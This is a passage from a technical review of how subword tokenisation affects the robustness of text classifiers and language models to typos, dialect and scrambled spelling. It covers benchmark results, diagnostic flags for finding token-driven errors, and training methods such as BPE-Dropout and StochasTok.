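The correlation of 0.86 may overstate how well the method works, though, because a single outlier can account for much of a correlation. Most of the 12 tokenisers had similar scores, but one was far behind, averaging only 73.4 on the original GLUE texts. It lacked the usual step of splitting text at spaces and punctuation before learning merges. Logistic regression also ignores word order and context, so it may help in choosing a tokeniser but can't show which misspelled sentences BERT will get wrong.

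### Other tokenisers

*TokSuite* compares a wider range of tokenisers, using 14 generative models with the same architecture and sources of training data. The models answered 40 simple questions by choosing how a sentence should end. Native speakers then rewrote the questions with realistic errors and variations. The table gives the relative loss of accuracy in English, so a fall from 80% to 72% counts as a 10% loss.

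| Tokeniser | Spelling and grammar errors | Noise | Word forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByT5 (single bytes) | 4% | 14% | 27% |
| TokenMonster | 8% | 10% | 23% |
| GPT-2 | 7% | 14% | 25% |
| Multilingual BERT | 11% | 18% | 23% |
| Average of all 14 | 11% | 15% | 24% |

"Noise" includes typos, scanning errors and missing spaces, and "word forms" includes contractions and words with different endings. ByT5, whose tokeniser produces no subword fragments, had the smallest loss from spelling and grammar errors. But its loss from changed word forms was above average, so subword segmentation can't be the only reason that unusual word forms cause errors.

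These losses may be overestimated because the researchers chose questions that most of the models answered correctly. A model that had answered the original wording correctly by luck could easily miss a rewritten version.

*TokSuite* concludes that the tokeniser affects robustness more than model size does. With the same tokeniser, models with 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters had average losses of 26%, 26% and 22%. These averages cover several languages as well as mathematical notation and decorative characters. The main exception was noise, the category that includes typos, where model sizes differed more, so the conclusion is weakest there.

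### When scrambled words become familiar

*Typoglycemia under the Hood* reports less damage than expected from a much more drastic change. The researchers sorted the inner letters of every Wikipedia word with at least four letters, so *should* became *shloud*. They fitted a new WordPiece tokeniser to the result, pre-trained a small BERT on it and tested the model on GLUE. They also trained a model on words with all their letters sorted.

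| Training text | Steps | GLUE average | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 500,000 | 0.712 | 0.847 |
| Inner letters sorted | 500,000 | 0.675 | 0.785 |
| Inner letters sorted | 2,000,000 | 0.709 | 0.842 |
| All letters sorted | 500,000 | 0.694 | 0.858 |
| All letters sorted | 2,000,000 | 0.694 | 0.844 |

Sorting the inner letters of words loses little information, because few words become identical. Of about 1.09 million distinct words in the British National Corpus, only 1,372 matched another word after the researchers sorted them (*form* and *from*, for example). When one of these words was hidden in a normal sentence, BERT ranked the correct word above its match 96.6% of the time.

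The sorted spellings also appeared often in the models' training. Each word always had the same sorted form, and common ones such as `shloud` had their own tokens. Ordinary misspellings vary more, so *should* may appear as *shoud* or *sholud*, both of which are rare in training data. The experiment suggests that odd spelling does little harm once a model has had enough training on it. Sorting may still do some harm, since the best sorted model had four times as much training as the normal one. On the sentiment task, the model with all letters sorted briefly beat the normal model, which suggests that differences of about a point are partly due to chance.

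### Typos in larger language models

Generative models can classify text without fine-tuning if the prompt lists the labels. In *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026) tested 41 models with up to 9 billion parameters on 500 requests to a voice assistant. The models had to choose the purpose of each request, such as setting an alarm, from a list of 60.

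Among the 28 models with more than 30% accuracy on clean text, swapping neighbouring words lowered accuracy by an average of 2.2 points. Typos lowered it more, but the drop varied greatly between models: Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lost 1.3 points, Qwen2-7B-Instruct 11.7 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B 25.9. Qwen2-7B-Instruct had the highest accuracy on clean requests (71.8%), so high accuracy on clean text did not guarantee robustness.

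The two Qwen models have essentially the same tokeniser and are similar in size, so differences in training must explain most of the gap between them. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the tokeniser largely determines robustness. Ganesh and colleagues generated only one set of typos, so the exact figures could change with another set. They also required the model to write the label exactly, so some of the losses may come from badly worded answers rather than wrong choices.

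#### Realistic and random typos

Most tests use artificial errors, because real misspellings paired with correct labels are hard to collect. Zhao, Liu and colleagues tried to make these errors more realistic in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025). Their program is more likely to use neighbouring keys and to alter long words, and it swaps two letters only if a typist would use different hands for them. English-speaking participants rated an average of 10 out of 15 of its sentences as natural, compared with 4.8 for random edits.

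The table shows the average performance of Gemma 3 4B, a small generative model, with each kind of error across English, German, French and Hindi. The inference task has three labels, so guessing would be about 33% accurate.

| Typo rate | Inference, random edits | Inference, realistic typos | Maths, random edits | Maths, realistic typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56.3% | 55.8% | 46.9% | 53.8% |
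| 40% | 48.8% | 49.3% | 26.0% | 42.7% |
| 70% | 40.7% | 43.2% | 12.0% | 38.8% |

Random edits did much more harm than realistic typos in maths, but in inference they did so only at the highest error rate. Tests with random edits may therefore be a fair guide to how ordinary typos affect classification, as long as the error rate is similar. Sperduti and Moreo describe a 2021 study that also supports this, in which people retyped questions without correcting their mistakes. Artificial errors did only slightly more harm than these real ones to question-answering models, including BERT and RoBERTa.

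Zhao and colleagues tested 18 models with up to 13 billion parameters and found that typos hurt natural language inference less than tasks that require several steps of reasoning. The larger Gemma and OLMo models also lost less performance than the smaller ones. With a 10% typo rate, the relative loss across all tasks and languages was 9.9% for the smallest Gemma model and 3.7% for the largest. The Qwen models showed no such trend.

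### Dialect in larger language models

In *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025), the test closest to classification uses yes-or-no questions about facts. The researchers took questions a model had answered correctly in standard American English and asked them again in other varieties of English. The table shows how many answers were still correct.

| | Gemma 2B | Mistral 7B | GPT-4o-mini |
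|---|---|---|---|
| Chicano English | 93.9% | 95.6% | 96.7% |
| African American English | 85.9% | 91.9% | 95.0% |
| Indian English | 86.9% | 90.2% | 93.6% |

The better models lost fewer correct answers, but even GPT-4o-mini got about one in twenty wrong in African American English. This method can only find losses because it leaves out questions that the model first got wrong. The model may have answered some of those correctly in dialect, and leaving them out makes the gap look larger. A paraphrase in standard English would probably change some answers too, so the table doesn't show how much of the loss is due to dialect.

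*Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) points out that most such tests use artificial or isolated sentences. It used 100 excerpts from recorded conversations instead, but it tested GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash on identifying features of the dialect and continuing the conversation, not on classifying the excerpts by sentiment or topic. None of these tests of larger models included the leading models of late 2026, which may make fewer errors.

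### How the same drop can hide different errors

Suppose a classifier labels 100 positive and 100 negative reviews and gets 90 of each right. After someone adds typos to the reviews, its accuracy falls from 90% to 80%, a net increase of 20 errors. The table shows three ways this could happen.

| | Positive reviews newly wrong | Negative reviews newly wrong | Reviews newly right |
|---|---|---|---|
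| Errors in both directions | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Errors in one direction | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| More changes in both directions | 20 | 20 | 20 |

In the second row, the fragments may be pushing the classifier towards "negative", but lost information could have the same effect if most of the training reviews were negative. In the third row, typos changed 60 predictions, three times as many as the drop in accuracy suggests. A spurious signal is also possible in the first row, because some fragments could push towards "positive" and others towards "negative".

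Most of the experiments above report only accuracy or a similar average, which can't distinguish between these cases. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) is unusual in reporting which way the ratings shift. All 19 models tested rated texts in African American English as less professional than standard English texts, and 18 rated them as more toxic. Such a consistent shift is hard to explain by lost information alone, but it could come from grammar or vocabulary as well as spelling.

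Ganesh and colleagues also measured calibration only on the clean requests, not the misspelled ones, so their results don't show how confident the classifier was in its new errors. Two classifiers can have the same accuracy even if one gives its new errors a probability of 0.55 and the other gives them 0.95. If the system sends every prediction below 0.8 to a person, that person will see all of the first classifier's new errors and none of the second's.

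## Diagnostics for finding these errors

A classifier's accuracy doesn't show which messages it got wrong because of their tokens. To find them, developers can first use *flags*, which pick out suspicious messages without human labels. They can then test the cause by changing one thing about a message and checking whether the classifier's label changes. Researchers developed most flags for other problems, such as recognising text on a new topic, and have rarely tried them on misspelled text.

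### How much a flag can help

Suppose a classifier labels 10,000 messages and gets 400 wrong, and a flag fires on 600 of the messages.

| | Wrong label | Right label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag fires | 120 | 480 | 600 |
| Flag doesn't fire | 280 | 9,120 | 9,400 |
| Total | 400 | 9,600 | 10,000 |

The flag catches 120 of the 400 errors, so its *recall* is 30%. Of the 600 flagged messages, 120 are errors, so its *precision* is 20%. The base rate of errors is 4%, so checking 600 random messages would find about 24. Checking the flagged messages finds five times as many but still misses 280 errors.

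A flag's precision depends on how common errors are. If the classifier got only 100 of 10,000 messages wrong and the flag still fired on 30% of wrong labels and 5% of right ones, it would flag 30 errors and 495 correct messages, a precision of under 6%. A flag that works well on a test set full of typos may therefore waste a lot of checking on cleaner text.

A developer can compute a flag without new labels but needs them to judge how well it finds errors. The developer could check all 600 flagged messages and a random sample of 500 of the rest. The random sample should contain only about 15 errors, so the estimate of the flag's recall would be rough, anywhere from about 21% to 43%.

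The classifier would probably have given low probabilities to some of the 120 errors, so its confidence scores alone would have caught them. A flag is most useful when it finds errors made with high confidence, so those are worth counting separately. The flagged errors may also have nothing to do with tokenisation, since messages full of rare words can be harder to classify for other reasons.

### Flags based on token counts

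The simplest flag compares a message's number of tokens per word, $r(x)$, with the fine-tuning data:

$$z(x) = \frac{r(x) - \bar r}{s_r},$$

where $\bar r$ is the average in the fine-tuning texts and $s_r$ the standard deviation. It fires on messages with many misspellings, unusual names or long words. Long messages can hide a single bad word, though. Writing *cofee* for *coffee* adds two tokens, which raises the ratio by 0.5 in a four-word message but by only 0.02 in a hundred-word one. Looking at the most heavily split word avoids this problem. Neither version would catch *overseasoned*, which BERT's tokeniser splits into just two tokens, or `teh` if it has its own vocabulary entry.

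Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, give some support for this flag. They randomly re-split English multiple-choice questions into different tokens, without changing any letters, and looked for features that predicted a generative model's wrong answers. Among questions with the same result under the usual segmentation, one extra token per word was associated with about two-thirds lower odds of a right answer. English texts usually differ by much less than that, and a difference of 0.1 tokens per word corresponds to about 10% lower odds. The number of tokens per word predicted sensitivity to re-splitting, which may differ from sensitivity to misspelling.

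A comparison across languages is less convincing. *The Token Tax* (2025) reports that all ten models tested on elementary maths questions in 16 languages were less accurate in languages with more tokens per word, but the relationship was statistically significant for only three models. Languages with more tokens per word often have less training data, which could explain the lower accuracy.

Another flag measures the share of a message's tokens that never occurred in fine-tuning:

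$$u(x) = \frac{1}{|T(x)|}\sum_{t \in T(x)} \mathbf{1}[c(t) = 0],$$

where $T(x)$ is the message's token sequence and $c(t)$ the number of times token $t$ occurs in the fine-tuning data. This can catch new slang and foreign words, but it misses the common fragments of *cofee*. Counting unseen *pairs* of neighbouring tokens within a word would probably catch them, but it would also fire on many rare words with correct spelling. Even a token that is truly absent from fine-tuning is often harmless if pre-training gave it a good vector.

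Checking which labels a token appeared with in the fine-tuning data adds useful information. *DeformAr* does this for models that find names in text. In its example, *European* occurs 22 times in the training data, 15 times as part of an organisation's name and 7 times outside any name, which gives a label entropy of 0.90 bits. Every token has its own label in that task, but a text classifier has only one label per message, so the label counts for `##ram` also reflect the other words in those messages.

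A developer can use the smallest vector norm in a message to look for under-trained tokens, because weight decay can shrink their input vectors towards zero. In Land and Bartolo's test of OLMo v1.7, checking the most suspicious 2% of vocabulary entries gave a recall of 92% and a precision of 18% for tokens that the model couldn't repeat. Failing to repeat a token is a different error from giving a text the wrong label. Small norms mark common words in BERT, so a developer would need to use the distance from unused entries there instead. Neither measure detects a misleading token that is well trained, such as the `superb` in *superbizarre*.

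Wegmann and colleagues' logistic regression can compare whole tokenisers, and the neighbourhood score for words like *movie* ranks vocabulary entries, but neither can identify which individual messages are affected.

### Surprisal

*Surprisal* measures how unexpected a text is to a language model. A generative model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it, and the average surprisal per character is

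$$S(x) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \log_2 p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1}),$$

where $n$ is the number of characters. Dividing by the number of tokens is more common, but it can understate the effect of a misspelling. The misspelled word has more tokens, and some of them may be easy to predict once the model has seen the first.

Unlike the token counts, surprisal can detect familiar tokens in an unfamiliar order. It should react to *cofee*, *chraming* and most other typos. But it reacts to anything unusual, including text the classifier can handle. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) compares surprisal with the classifier's own confidence. The researchers trained RoBERTa as the classifier and GPT-2 as the language model on one dataset, then tested how well each method distinguished that dataset's texts from another's. In the table, 100 means perfect separation and 50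 means guessing.

| Training data | New data | Separation by surprisal | Separation by confidence | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | Business reviews | 98.7 | 57.5 | +0.6 points |
| Short film reviews | Long film reviews | 97.9 | 66.2 | −1.8 points |
| Business reviews | Short film reviews | 98.9 | 85.9 | −9.3 points |
| SNLI | MNLI | 96.7 | 75.6 | −12.2 points |

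In the first row, surprisal separated the two sources almost perfectly, but the classifier was slightly more accurate on the new source. A developer who used surprisal to find errors would have checked nearly every business review, even though the error rate there was no higher. When the new texts belonged to categories absent from training, confidence detected them better, scoring 78.9 on news articles against 60.2 for surprisal. Both methods generally failed on datasets designed to expose shortcuts.

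The researchers didn't test misspellings. A surprisal flag would probably have high recall but low precision on them, because it should also fire on typos in unimportant words, which *Adv-BERT* found rarely change the label.

### Distance from the training texts

Some flags use the classifier's internal vector for a text instead. The *Mahalanobis distance* compares a text's pooled vector $h$ with the average vector $\mu_c$ of the training texts for each label $c$:

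$$d(x) = \min_c\,(h-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_c).$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ describes how the training vectors vary around their averages. Its inverse gives more weight to directions in which the training texts differ little, so a small step in such a direction can count more than a large step elsewhere.

*Decomposing Representations for Deterministic Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) tests image models and describes two variants. One ignores the labels and uses a single average for all the training data. The other subtracts this label-free distance from the ordinary one, which reduces the effect of an input being unusual in general. *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection* (2021) applies the distance to language models to recognise text from outside the training domain.

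It may work on misspellings, since *BERTwich* (2023) reports that words and their noisy spellings lie extremely far apart in BERT's vector space. However, a long message may dilute the effect of one such word on the pooled vector. The closest test on misspelled text is Gasparin and Detommaso's work on calibration, but they didn't report how many errors a fixed threshold would catch.

Distance can also miss a misleading fragment such as `superb`, which may move a complaint closer to genuine praise.

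### Disagreement between segmentations

A more direct flag cuts the same text in several ways and counts how often the label changes:

$$D(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}\big[\hat y(T_k)\neq \hat y(T_0)\big].$$

Here $T_0$ is the usual segmentation, $T_1$ to $T_K$ are alternatives, and $\hat y$ is the predicted label. The letters stay the same, so only the tokens can cause a change in the label. This flag could catch *superbizarre*, because some of the alternatives would break up `superb` or keep `bizarre` whole. It would miss errors that occur under every segmentation. For example, no segmentation of *cofee* contains the token `coffee`, because the misspelling lacks an "f".

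The choice of alternative tokenisations matters. *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?* (Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of *cab*, which a vocabulary of `a`, `b`, `c`, `ab`, `ca` and `cab` can tokenise in four ways, three of which break up the word. The number of possible tokenisations grows exponentially with the length of the text, so one chosen at random usually has much smaller pieces than the tokeniser would produce. A label may then change only because the input looks nothing like the training data.

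*Broken Tokens?* (2025) measured this effect in three generative models. When text was split into tokens at random, Qwen-2.5 kept 93.4% of its usual performance, Llama-3.1 87.7% and OLMo-2 73.1%. For a model like OLMo-2, many disagreements would be false alarms. Performance fell more on multiple-choice questions, the task closest to classification, than on short-answer questions. Ghosh and Jyothi found the opposite across 27 languages, so neither result is a safe guide to text classifiers.

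Randomly skipping some of the tokeniser's merges is a milder way to produce alternative segmentations. In *BPE-Dropout* (2019), skipping each merge with a probability of 0.1 made sentences about 1.25 times as long in tokens. This is closer to the normal length but still longer, so a fair comparison should include alternatives with as many tokens as the normal segmentation.

Chirkova and colleagues instead sampled segmentations according to the probability a language model assigned them. For 90% of the words in Wikipedia text, GPT-2 gave the usual segmentation a probability above 0.999. For 0.7% of words, including *semiaquatic* and *temnospondyls*, the probability was below 0.5. A flag based on this method would mostly re-segment words whose usual segmentation is uncertain. Non-standard segmentations were also more common in tweets (4.2%) than in news (0.4%), which is consistent with informal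 spelling making the usual segmentation less certain. The method is slow because it scores up to 128 segmentations of each word, and Chirkova and colleagues designed it for analysis rather than everyday use.

Disagreement between segmentations doesn't show which label is right. In *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, Jain, Day and Can (2026) found that alternative segmentations let a 7-billion-parameter model solve some problems it had failed with the usual segmentation, but could hurt its performance on easy ones. A majority vote over segmentations could therefore introduce errors as well as remove them.

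### Comparing four versions of a text

A flag can suggest that a message's tokens affected its label, but testing this requires a controlled comparison. Correcting the spelling and rerunning the classifier does not isolate the effect of the tokens, because it also changes the letters. If the correction restores the right label, the error may have come from a misleading fragment, the loss of the word's stem, or a learned link between that misspelling and a label.

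Two extra versions help distinguish these explanations. The table shows them for the complaint *the manual was unhelpful*, with a toy vocabulary and invented results. The margin is the logit for "complaint" minus the logit for "praise", so a positive margin means the classifier chose the right label.

| Spelling | Segmentation | Tokens | Margin | Probability of "complaint" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
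| *unhelpful* | usual | `un`, `##help`, `##ful` | 2.0 | 0.88 |
| *unhelpful* | different | `un`, `##hel`, `##p`, `##ful` | 1.4 | 0.80 |
| *unnhelpful* | usual | `un`, `##nh`, `##elp`, `##ful` | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| *unnhelpful* | keeps the stem | `un`, `##n`, `##help`, `##ful` | 1.2 | 0.77 |

The typo lowered the margin by 2.5. Re-cutting the misspelled word to restore `##help` recovered 1.7 of that, so most of the loss came from how the tokeniser cut the word. The remaining 0.8 is the effect of the extra letter when the stem is intact. Re-cutting the correctly spelled word lowered the margin by 0.6, which measures the effect of an unfamiliar segmentation without a misspelling.

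The 0.6 and the 1.7 both measure an effect of segmentation, but they can differ because the two pairs of versions contain different fragments. The 0.8 combines the effect of spelling with the effects of the extra token `##n` and the unfamiliar sequence around it, because an encoder receives spelling only through tokens.

To run the comparison, a developer has to bypass the tokeniser and give the encoder the token IDs directly. The three altered versions in the table each have four tokens, so differences between their results can't come from length. *Does Morphological Correctness Matter for Tokenization?* (2026) applies a related control, with scrambled cuts, to Tagalog, in which an affix can sit inside the root (*sulat*, "write", becomes *sumulat*, "wrote"). Its tokeniser, which keeps the root together, improved machine translation, and the paper concludes that the number of tokens didn't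 explain the gain.

The comparison works better for some typos than others. Kaplan and colleagues give the example of *develfopment*, a misspelling of *development* that becomes `dev`, `elf`, `op`, `ment`. The stray *f* is in the middle of *develop*, so no segmentation can keep that stem. The best available segmentation keeps the longest undamaged piece.

A classifier's failure to recover after the stem is restored can also be misleading. If the classifier was not trained on the sequence `un`, `##n`, `##help`, `##ful`, the new segmentation may cause a new error that hides the benefit of restoring the stem. Hofmann and colleagues avoided part of this problem by fine-tuning DelBERT on the new segmentation, but this compares two classifiers rather than two inputs to the same one.

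#### A label that changes for another reason

Splitting a word differently can change the label even when the error came from the labelled data. Suppose *dont* has its own well-trained token, and the classifier has learned from the labelled data to associate it with complaints. If a developer splits *dont* into `don`, `##t` and the label changes from "complaint" to "praise", they might wrongly blame the usual segmentation for the error.

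If the label changes when a word such as *dont* is split into different tokens, the label depended on the original tokens. This test doesn't show how the dependence arose. To find out, the developer would have to count the labels of the training texts that contain the word, or balance those labels and retrain the classifier.

#### Counting the changes

A single message can change label by chance, so the comparison needs many messages. Suppose restoring the stem corrects the labels of 90 misspelled messages but makes 30 correct labels wrong. Accuracy reflects only the net gain of 60, although the segmentation affected 120 labels. If restoring the stem made no difference on average, these changes would split about evenly, and a split as uneven as 90 to 30 would almost never occur by chance.

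The direction of the errors matters too, but misleading fragments and lost information can both cause errors that mostly replace "complaint" with "praise". Checking the label frequencies in the training data helps to tell the two causes apart.

Changes in confidence are easier to compare as margins (log-odds) than as probabilities. A fall from 0.99 to 0.95 lowers the margin by 1.7, almost as much as the 1.8 for a fall from 0.60 to 0.20, even though the change in probability is much smaller. Recording only label changes would miss the first fall, though a shift of the same size would have changed the label if the decision had been closer.

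#### Existing versions of the test

Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, used three of these versions. They gave generative models definitions such as *a young swan* and asked for the word (*cygnet*). They inserted a random letter or digit into the most important words, so *young* might become *youneg*, which one tokeniser cuts into `you` and `neg`. As a control, they cut the correct spelling into the same number of tokens, for example `y` and `oung`.

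One typo reduced accuracy on questions the models had originally answered correctly to 86% for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and 95% for the 27-billion-parameter version. Tsuji and colleagues used the control to find parts of the network that respond to typos rather than to extra tokens. They didn't use it to measure how much of the lost accuracy came from each cause, and they didn't test a version of the misspelled word with its stem restored.

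Jain and colleagues compared typos with re-cutting inside OLMo-2-7B. Both changed the model's vector for a prompt, but less so as pre-training went on, except in the last layer. This suggests that a model can partly learn to treat different token sequences as the same text. No published study appears to have run all four versions on a fine-tuned text classifier.

### Which tokens moved the label

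*Attribution* methods estimate how much each token contributed to a prediction. One approach hides a token and measures how the margin changes:

$$a_i = m(x) - m(x \text{ with token } i \text{ hidden}).$$

Gradients give a faster estimate because they don't require rerunning the classifier for every token. Either method can show whether a classifier responded to a fragment such as `superb`, so attribution is a good way to find candidates for re-cutting.

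In *Detecting Spells in Fantasy Literature with a Transformer Based Artificial Intelligence*, Moravek, Zender and Müller (2023) fine-tuned an encoder to recognise sentences that contain a magic spell, training it on the first six Harry Potter novels and testing it on the seventh. The tokeniser had no entries for most of the spells, so it split them into pieces. When the researchers examined *sectumsempra*, they found that some of its pieces counted strongly as evidence of a spell and others as evidence against one.

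Any tool that reports one score per word can hide the influence of individual subword fragments. If two fragments contribute +1.2 and −1.0, their sum is 0.2, and the word looks unimportant. Reporting the fragments separately would show that each had a large influence.

Moravek and colleagues also trained a version that labelled individual tokens. It wrongly marked words such as *charming* and *vunderful*, a dialect spelling of *wonderful*, as parts of spells. The researchers suspected this happened because the words shared fragments with real spells. To check, they added 173 spells to the vocabulary as whole tokens and retrained the model, and false positives fell sharply. That supports their explanation, though retraining also changed the rest of the model. For whole sentences, the F1 score rose from 0.770 to 0.838 when only spoken spells counted, but barely changed when spell names also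 counted (0.871 to 0.873).

*CUE* (2023) uses a related method to find tokens that make BERT's predictions uncertain. In one example, BERT failed to recognise the emotion "love" in a sentence with *beloved*, which its tokeniser had split into three parts. The paper suggests that the split made the emotion harder to recognise, which is plausible, but it reports no test with *beloved* kept whole. It does report a test of another suspicious phrase, *itchy trigger finger*. Hiding the phrase or replacing it with more common words lowered the uncertainty and changed the label. Replacing the phrase has the same limitation as correcting a misspelling, because it changes the wording as well as the tokens.

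Attribution can only score tokens that are present. If a misspelling removes the token `bizarre`, the missing evidence gets no score. When an error comes entirely from lost information, the remaining tokens may all show only small contributions, with none standing out as the cause.

Hiding a fragment can also break up a familiar word. If `##ili` is hidden in `mob`, `##ili`, `##ze`, the input no longer contains the familiar sequence for *mobilize*, so the change in the margin reflects both the missing token and the broken word. Hiding all of a word's fragments together avoids this but doesn't show the effect of each fragment. The four-version comparison is a better test of a suspect segmentation because it keeps every letter in place.

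### Behavioural testing with Azimuth

*Behavioural tests* change a text in ways that shouldn't affect its correct label and check whether the prediction stays the same. Gauthier-Melançon, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2022) built such tests into *Azimuth*, an open-source tool for text classifiers that also includes attribution and several flags. They tried it on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, with a dataset of requests to a virtual assistant. The classifier had to choose among 150 purposes, such as reporting lost luggage, or reject the request as out of scope.

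The classifier was right on about 94% of the validation requests, but it failed roughly 22% to 25% of the typo tests. The failure rate was similar on the training data. The original predictions there were 99.2% accurate, so most of those failures must have changed a right answer to a wrong one. Punctuation changes caused failures only about 2% of the time.

Of the diagnostics in this section, these tests come closest to measuring the failure directly, because they give an encoder misspelled text and check whether the label changes. The failure rate depends on the typos used, and Azimuth's artificial typos may differ from those of real users. The tests also don't identify the cause. The classifier failed on requests about lost luggage when *luggage* was misspelled, and on requests to redeem rewards when *rewards* was. In each case, the subword fragments may have misled it, or it may have lost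 the one word it relied on.

A classifier can also depend too much on one form of a correctly spelled word. For questions about whether a restaurant accepts reservations, the classifier relied heavily on the plural *reservations* and made mistakes when the request used the singular. It had probably overfitted to the plural in its training examples. A developer who saw only the errors might have blamed the tokeniser.

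Azimuth's flags gave mixed results. Accuracy was about 10% lower than average on requests with no close match in the training data, so that flag was somewhat useful. Another flag, based on the model's uncertainty, picked out 48 requests, and the classifier got only about 30% of them right. That gives the flag a precision of around 70% at finding errors, but most of those requests were out of scope, which is a different problem from unfamiliar subwords. Gauthier-Melançon and colleagues don't report how many typo failures either flag would have caught.

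### Finding patterns nobody suspected

Typo tests only find problems that a developer has thought to look for. UNMASK, a system by Ravuru and Srivastava, doesn't need a developer to list possible problems first. A language model reads training texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns that might act as shortcuts. It writes each pattern as a short piece of code that returns true or false, such as a check for whether the second sentence contains *never*, *no* or *not*.

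The system then removes duplicates, repairs faulty code and tests whether each pattern appears with a label more often than chance would explain. A pattern must pass this test on two separate parts of the data. The table shows how many patterns passed for MNLI and for CivilComments, a large set of online comments with toxicity labels.

| Stage | MNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns proposed | 625 | 1,695 |
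| After removing duplicate descriptions | 395 | 506 |
| With working code | 301 | 418 |
| After removing patterns that match the same texts | 172 | 223 |
| Selected for their link with a label | 10 | 10 |
| Confirmed in BERT | 9 | 10 |
| Confirmed in RoBERTa | 6 | 10 |

The last two rows come from Ravuru and Srivastava's editing test, in which GPT-4o rewrites each text to remove the pattern and another model judges whether the meaning is preserved. Removing word overlap between the two sentences of an MNLI pair lowered the probability of "entailment" by 11 to 15 percentage points. Removing negation words lowered the probability of "contradiction" by about 8 points.

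These *counterfactual edits* are stronger evidence than a correlation, but they change more than the pattern being tested. In an audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 kept the right label. The rewriting model also removed other patterns that occurred in the same text, so each measured effect is an upper limit. In CivilComments, removing frequent use of *you* lowered the probability of "toxic" by about 40 points, but some of those edits may also have removed an insult. Removing insults such as *idiot* had the largest effect, about 67 points, but many people would call insults legitimate evidence of toxicity rather than a shortcut.

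A model may use a pattern even if the test doesn't confirm it. In MNLI, the pattern most strongly linked to a label combined *always* or *every* in one sentence with *never* or *no* in the other. It failed the test in both models, but its average effect was 7.4 points, close to the 7.9 for negation words, which passed. The pattern matched only 1% of the contradictions, so there were probably too few examples to confirm it.

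The same problem would be worse for rare fragments. UNMASK searched for patterns in samples of 5,000 texts. A fragment like `##ram`, found in 8 of 10,000 reviews, would appear in about four of them, and splitting the sample in two would leave too few cases for any statistical test.

For sentiment, Ravuru and Srivastava could test five patterns in one set of film reviews and eight in another, all of them lists of opinion words. Removing a pattern lowered the probability of the associated label by less than one point on average. BERT may still rely on words like *superb* despite this small drop. The edits had to preserve the meaning, so the rewriting model presumably replaced praise with other praise, which BERT recognised just as well.

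The confirmed patterns all describe words, word overlap or length, not fragments. Extending the method to fragments would take two changes. The code would have to run on the token sequence instead of the text, with patterns such as "`superb` is followed by a token that continues the word". The edit could then segment the same letters differently instead of rewriting the text, which would leave the wording, meaning and correct label unchanged.

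## Changes to tokenisers and training that reduce the errors

Developers can reduce these errors by changing how the tokeniser splits words, which vectors the pieces get, or what text the model trains on. These changes can also help identify what caused an error. If an error disappears when only the segmentation changes, the segmentation caused it. But most of the studies below also retrain the model, and extra training can improve a classifier for other reasons.

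### Training on random segmentations

Byte-pair encoding normally splits a word the same way every time. *BPE-Dropout* proposes randomly skipping some merges during training, so *unrelated* may be one token in one sentence and `un` + `relat` + `ed` or `un` + `rel` + `ated` in others. After training, the tokeniser returns to its usual segmentation, so the finished model is hardly any slower.

Cutting words at random during training gives the model practice with fragments that the tokeniser usually merges into longer tokens. It also gives tokens with similar spellings more similar embeddings. After this training, 29% of the four-letter sequences in a token's ten nearest neighbours also occurred in the token itself, compared with 18% after ordinary training.

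The researchers tested the method on translation, not classification. They misspelled about 10% of the words in the source text and scored the results with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation.

| | Ordinary, clean | Ordinary, misspelled | Random cuts, clean | Random cuts, misspelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 27.4 | 24.5 | 28.0 | 26.0 |
| German to English | 32.7 | 29.7 | 34.2 | 32.0 |
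| English to French, 4 million sentences | 33.4 | 30.3 | 33.9 | 32.1 |
| English to French, 16 million sentences | 34.4 | 31.2 | 34.8 | 32.9 |

Misspellings lowered the ordinary models' scores by about 3 points. Random segmentation reduced that loss by 28% to 44%, although neither kind of model had trained on misspellings. Unfamiliar subword splits therefore seem to explain part of the loss, but more than half of it remained.

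*BPE-Dropout* needs a byte-pair tokeniser, but *StochasTok* (2025) describes a method that works with any tokeniser. It starts from the usual segmentation, picks a token at random, splits it into two smaller vocabulary entries and repeats. In *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that this method can't produce every segmentation. For example, it can't split `revolution` into `re`, `vol`, `ution` if the vocabulary contains neither `revol` nor `volution`. They developed versions that choose uniformly among the possible segmentations.

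Steger and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with about a billion parameters on puzzles about letters, such as which of four words ends in *o*. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model solved 94.0% of them, but splitting the questions into tokens at random places lowered its accuracy by 29.8 points. The letters stayed the same, so segmentation alone caused the loss. After fine-tuning with *StochasTok*, with one extra split for every two tokens, the model solved 94.8%, and random splitting lowered its accuracy by only 0.5 points.

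When a model can't be retrained, putting examples with randomly split words in the prompt can help a little. Random splits in the question lowered a larger Llama model's accuracy on school science questions by 4.4 points when the prompt had ten ordinary examples, but by only 1.6 points when those examples were randomly split too.

These tests used correct spelling. The closest evidence on misspellings comes from Steger and colleagues, who pre-trained a much smaller model, with 50 million parameters, on random segmentations and then tested it on the TokSuite questions with the usual segmentation.

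| TokSuite questions | Ordinary pre-training | Random segmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Historical spelling | 0.350 | 0.500 |
| Keyboard errors | 0.293 | 0.415 |
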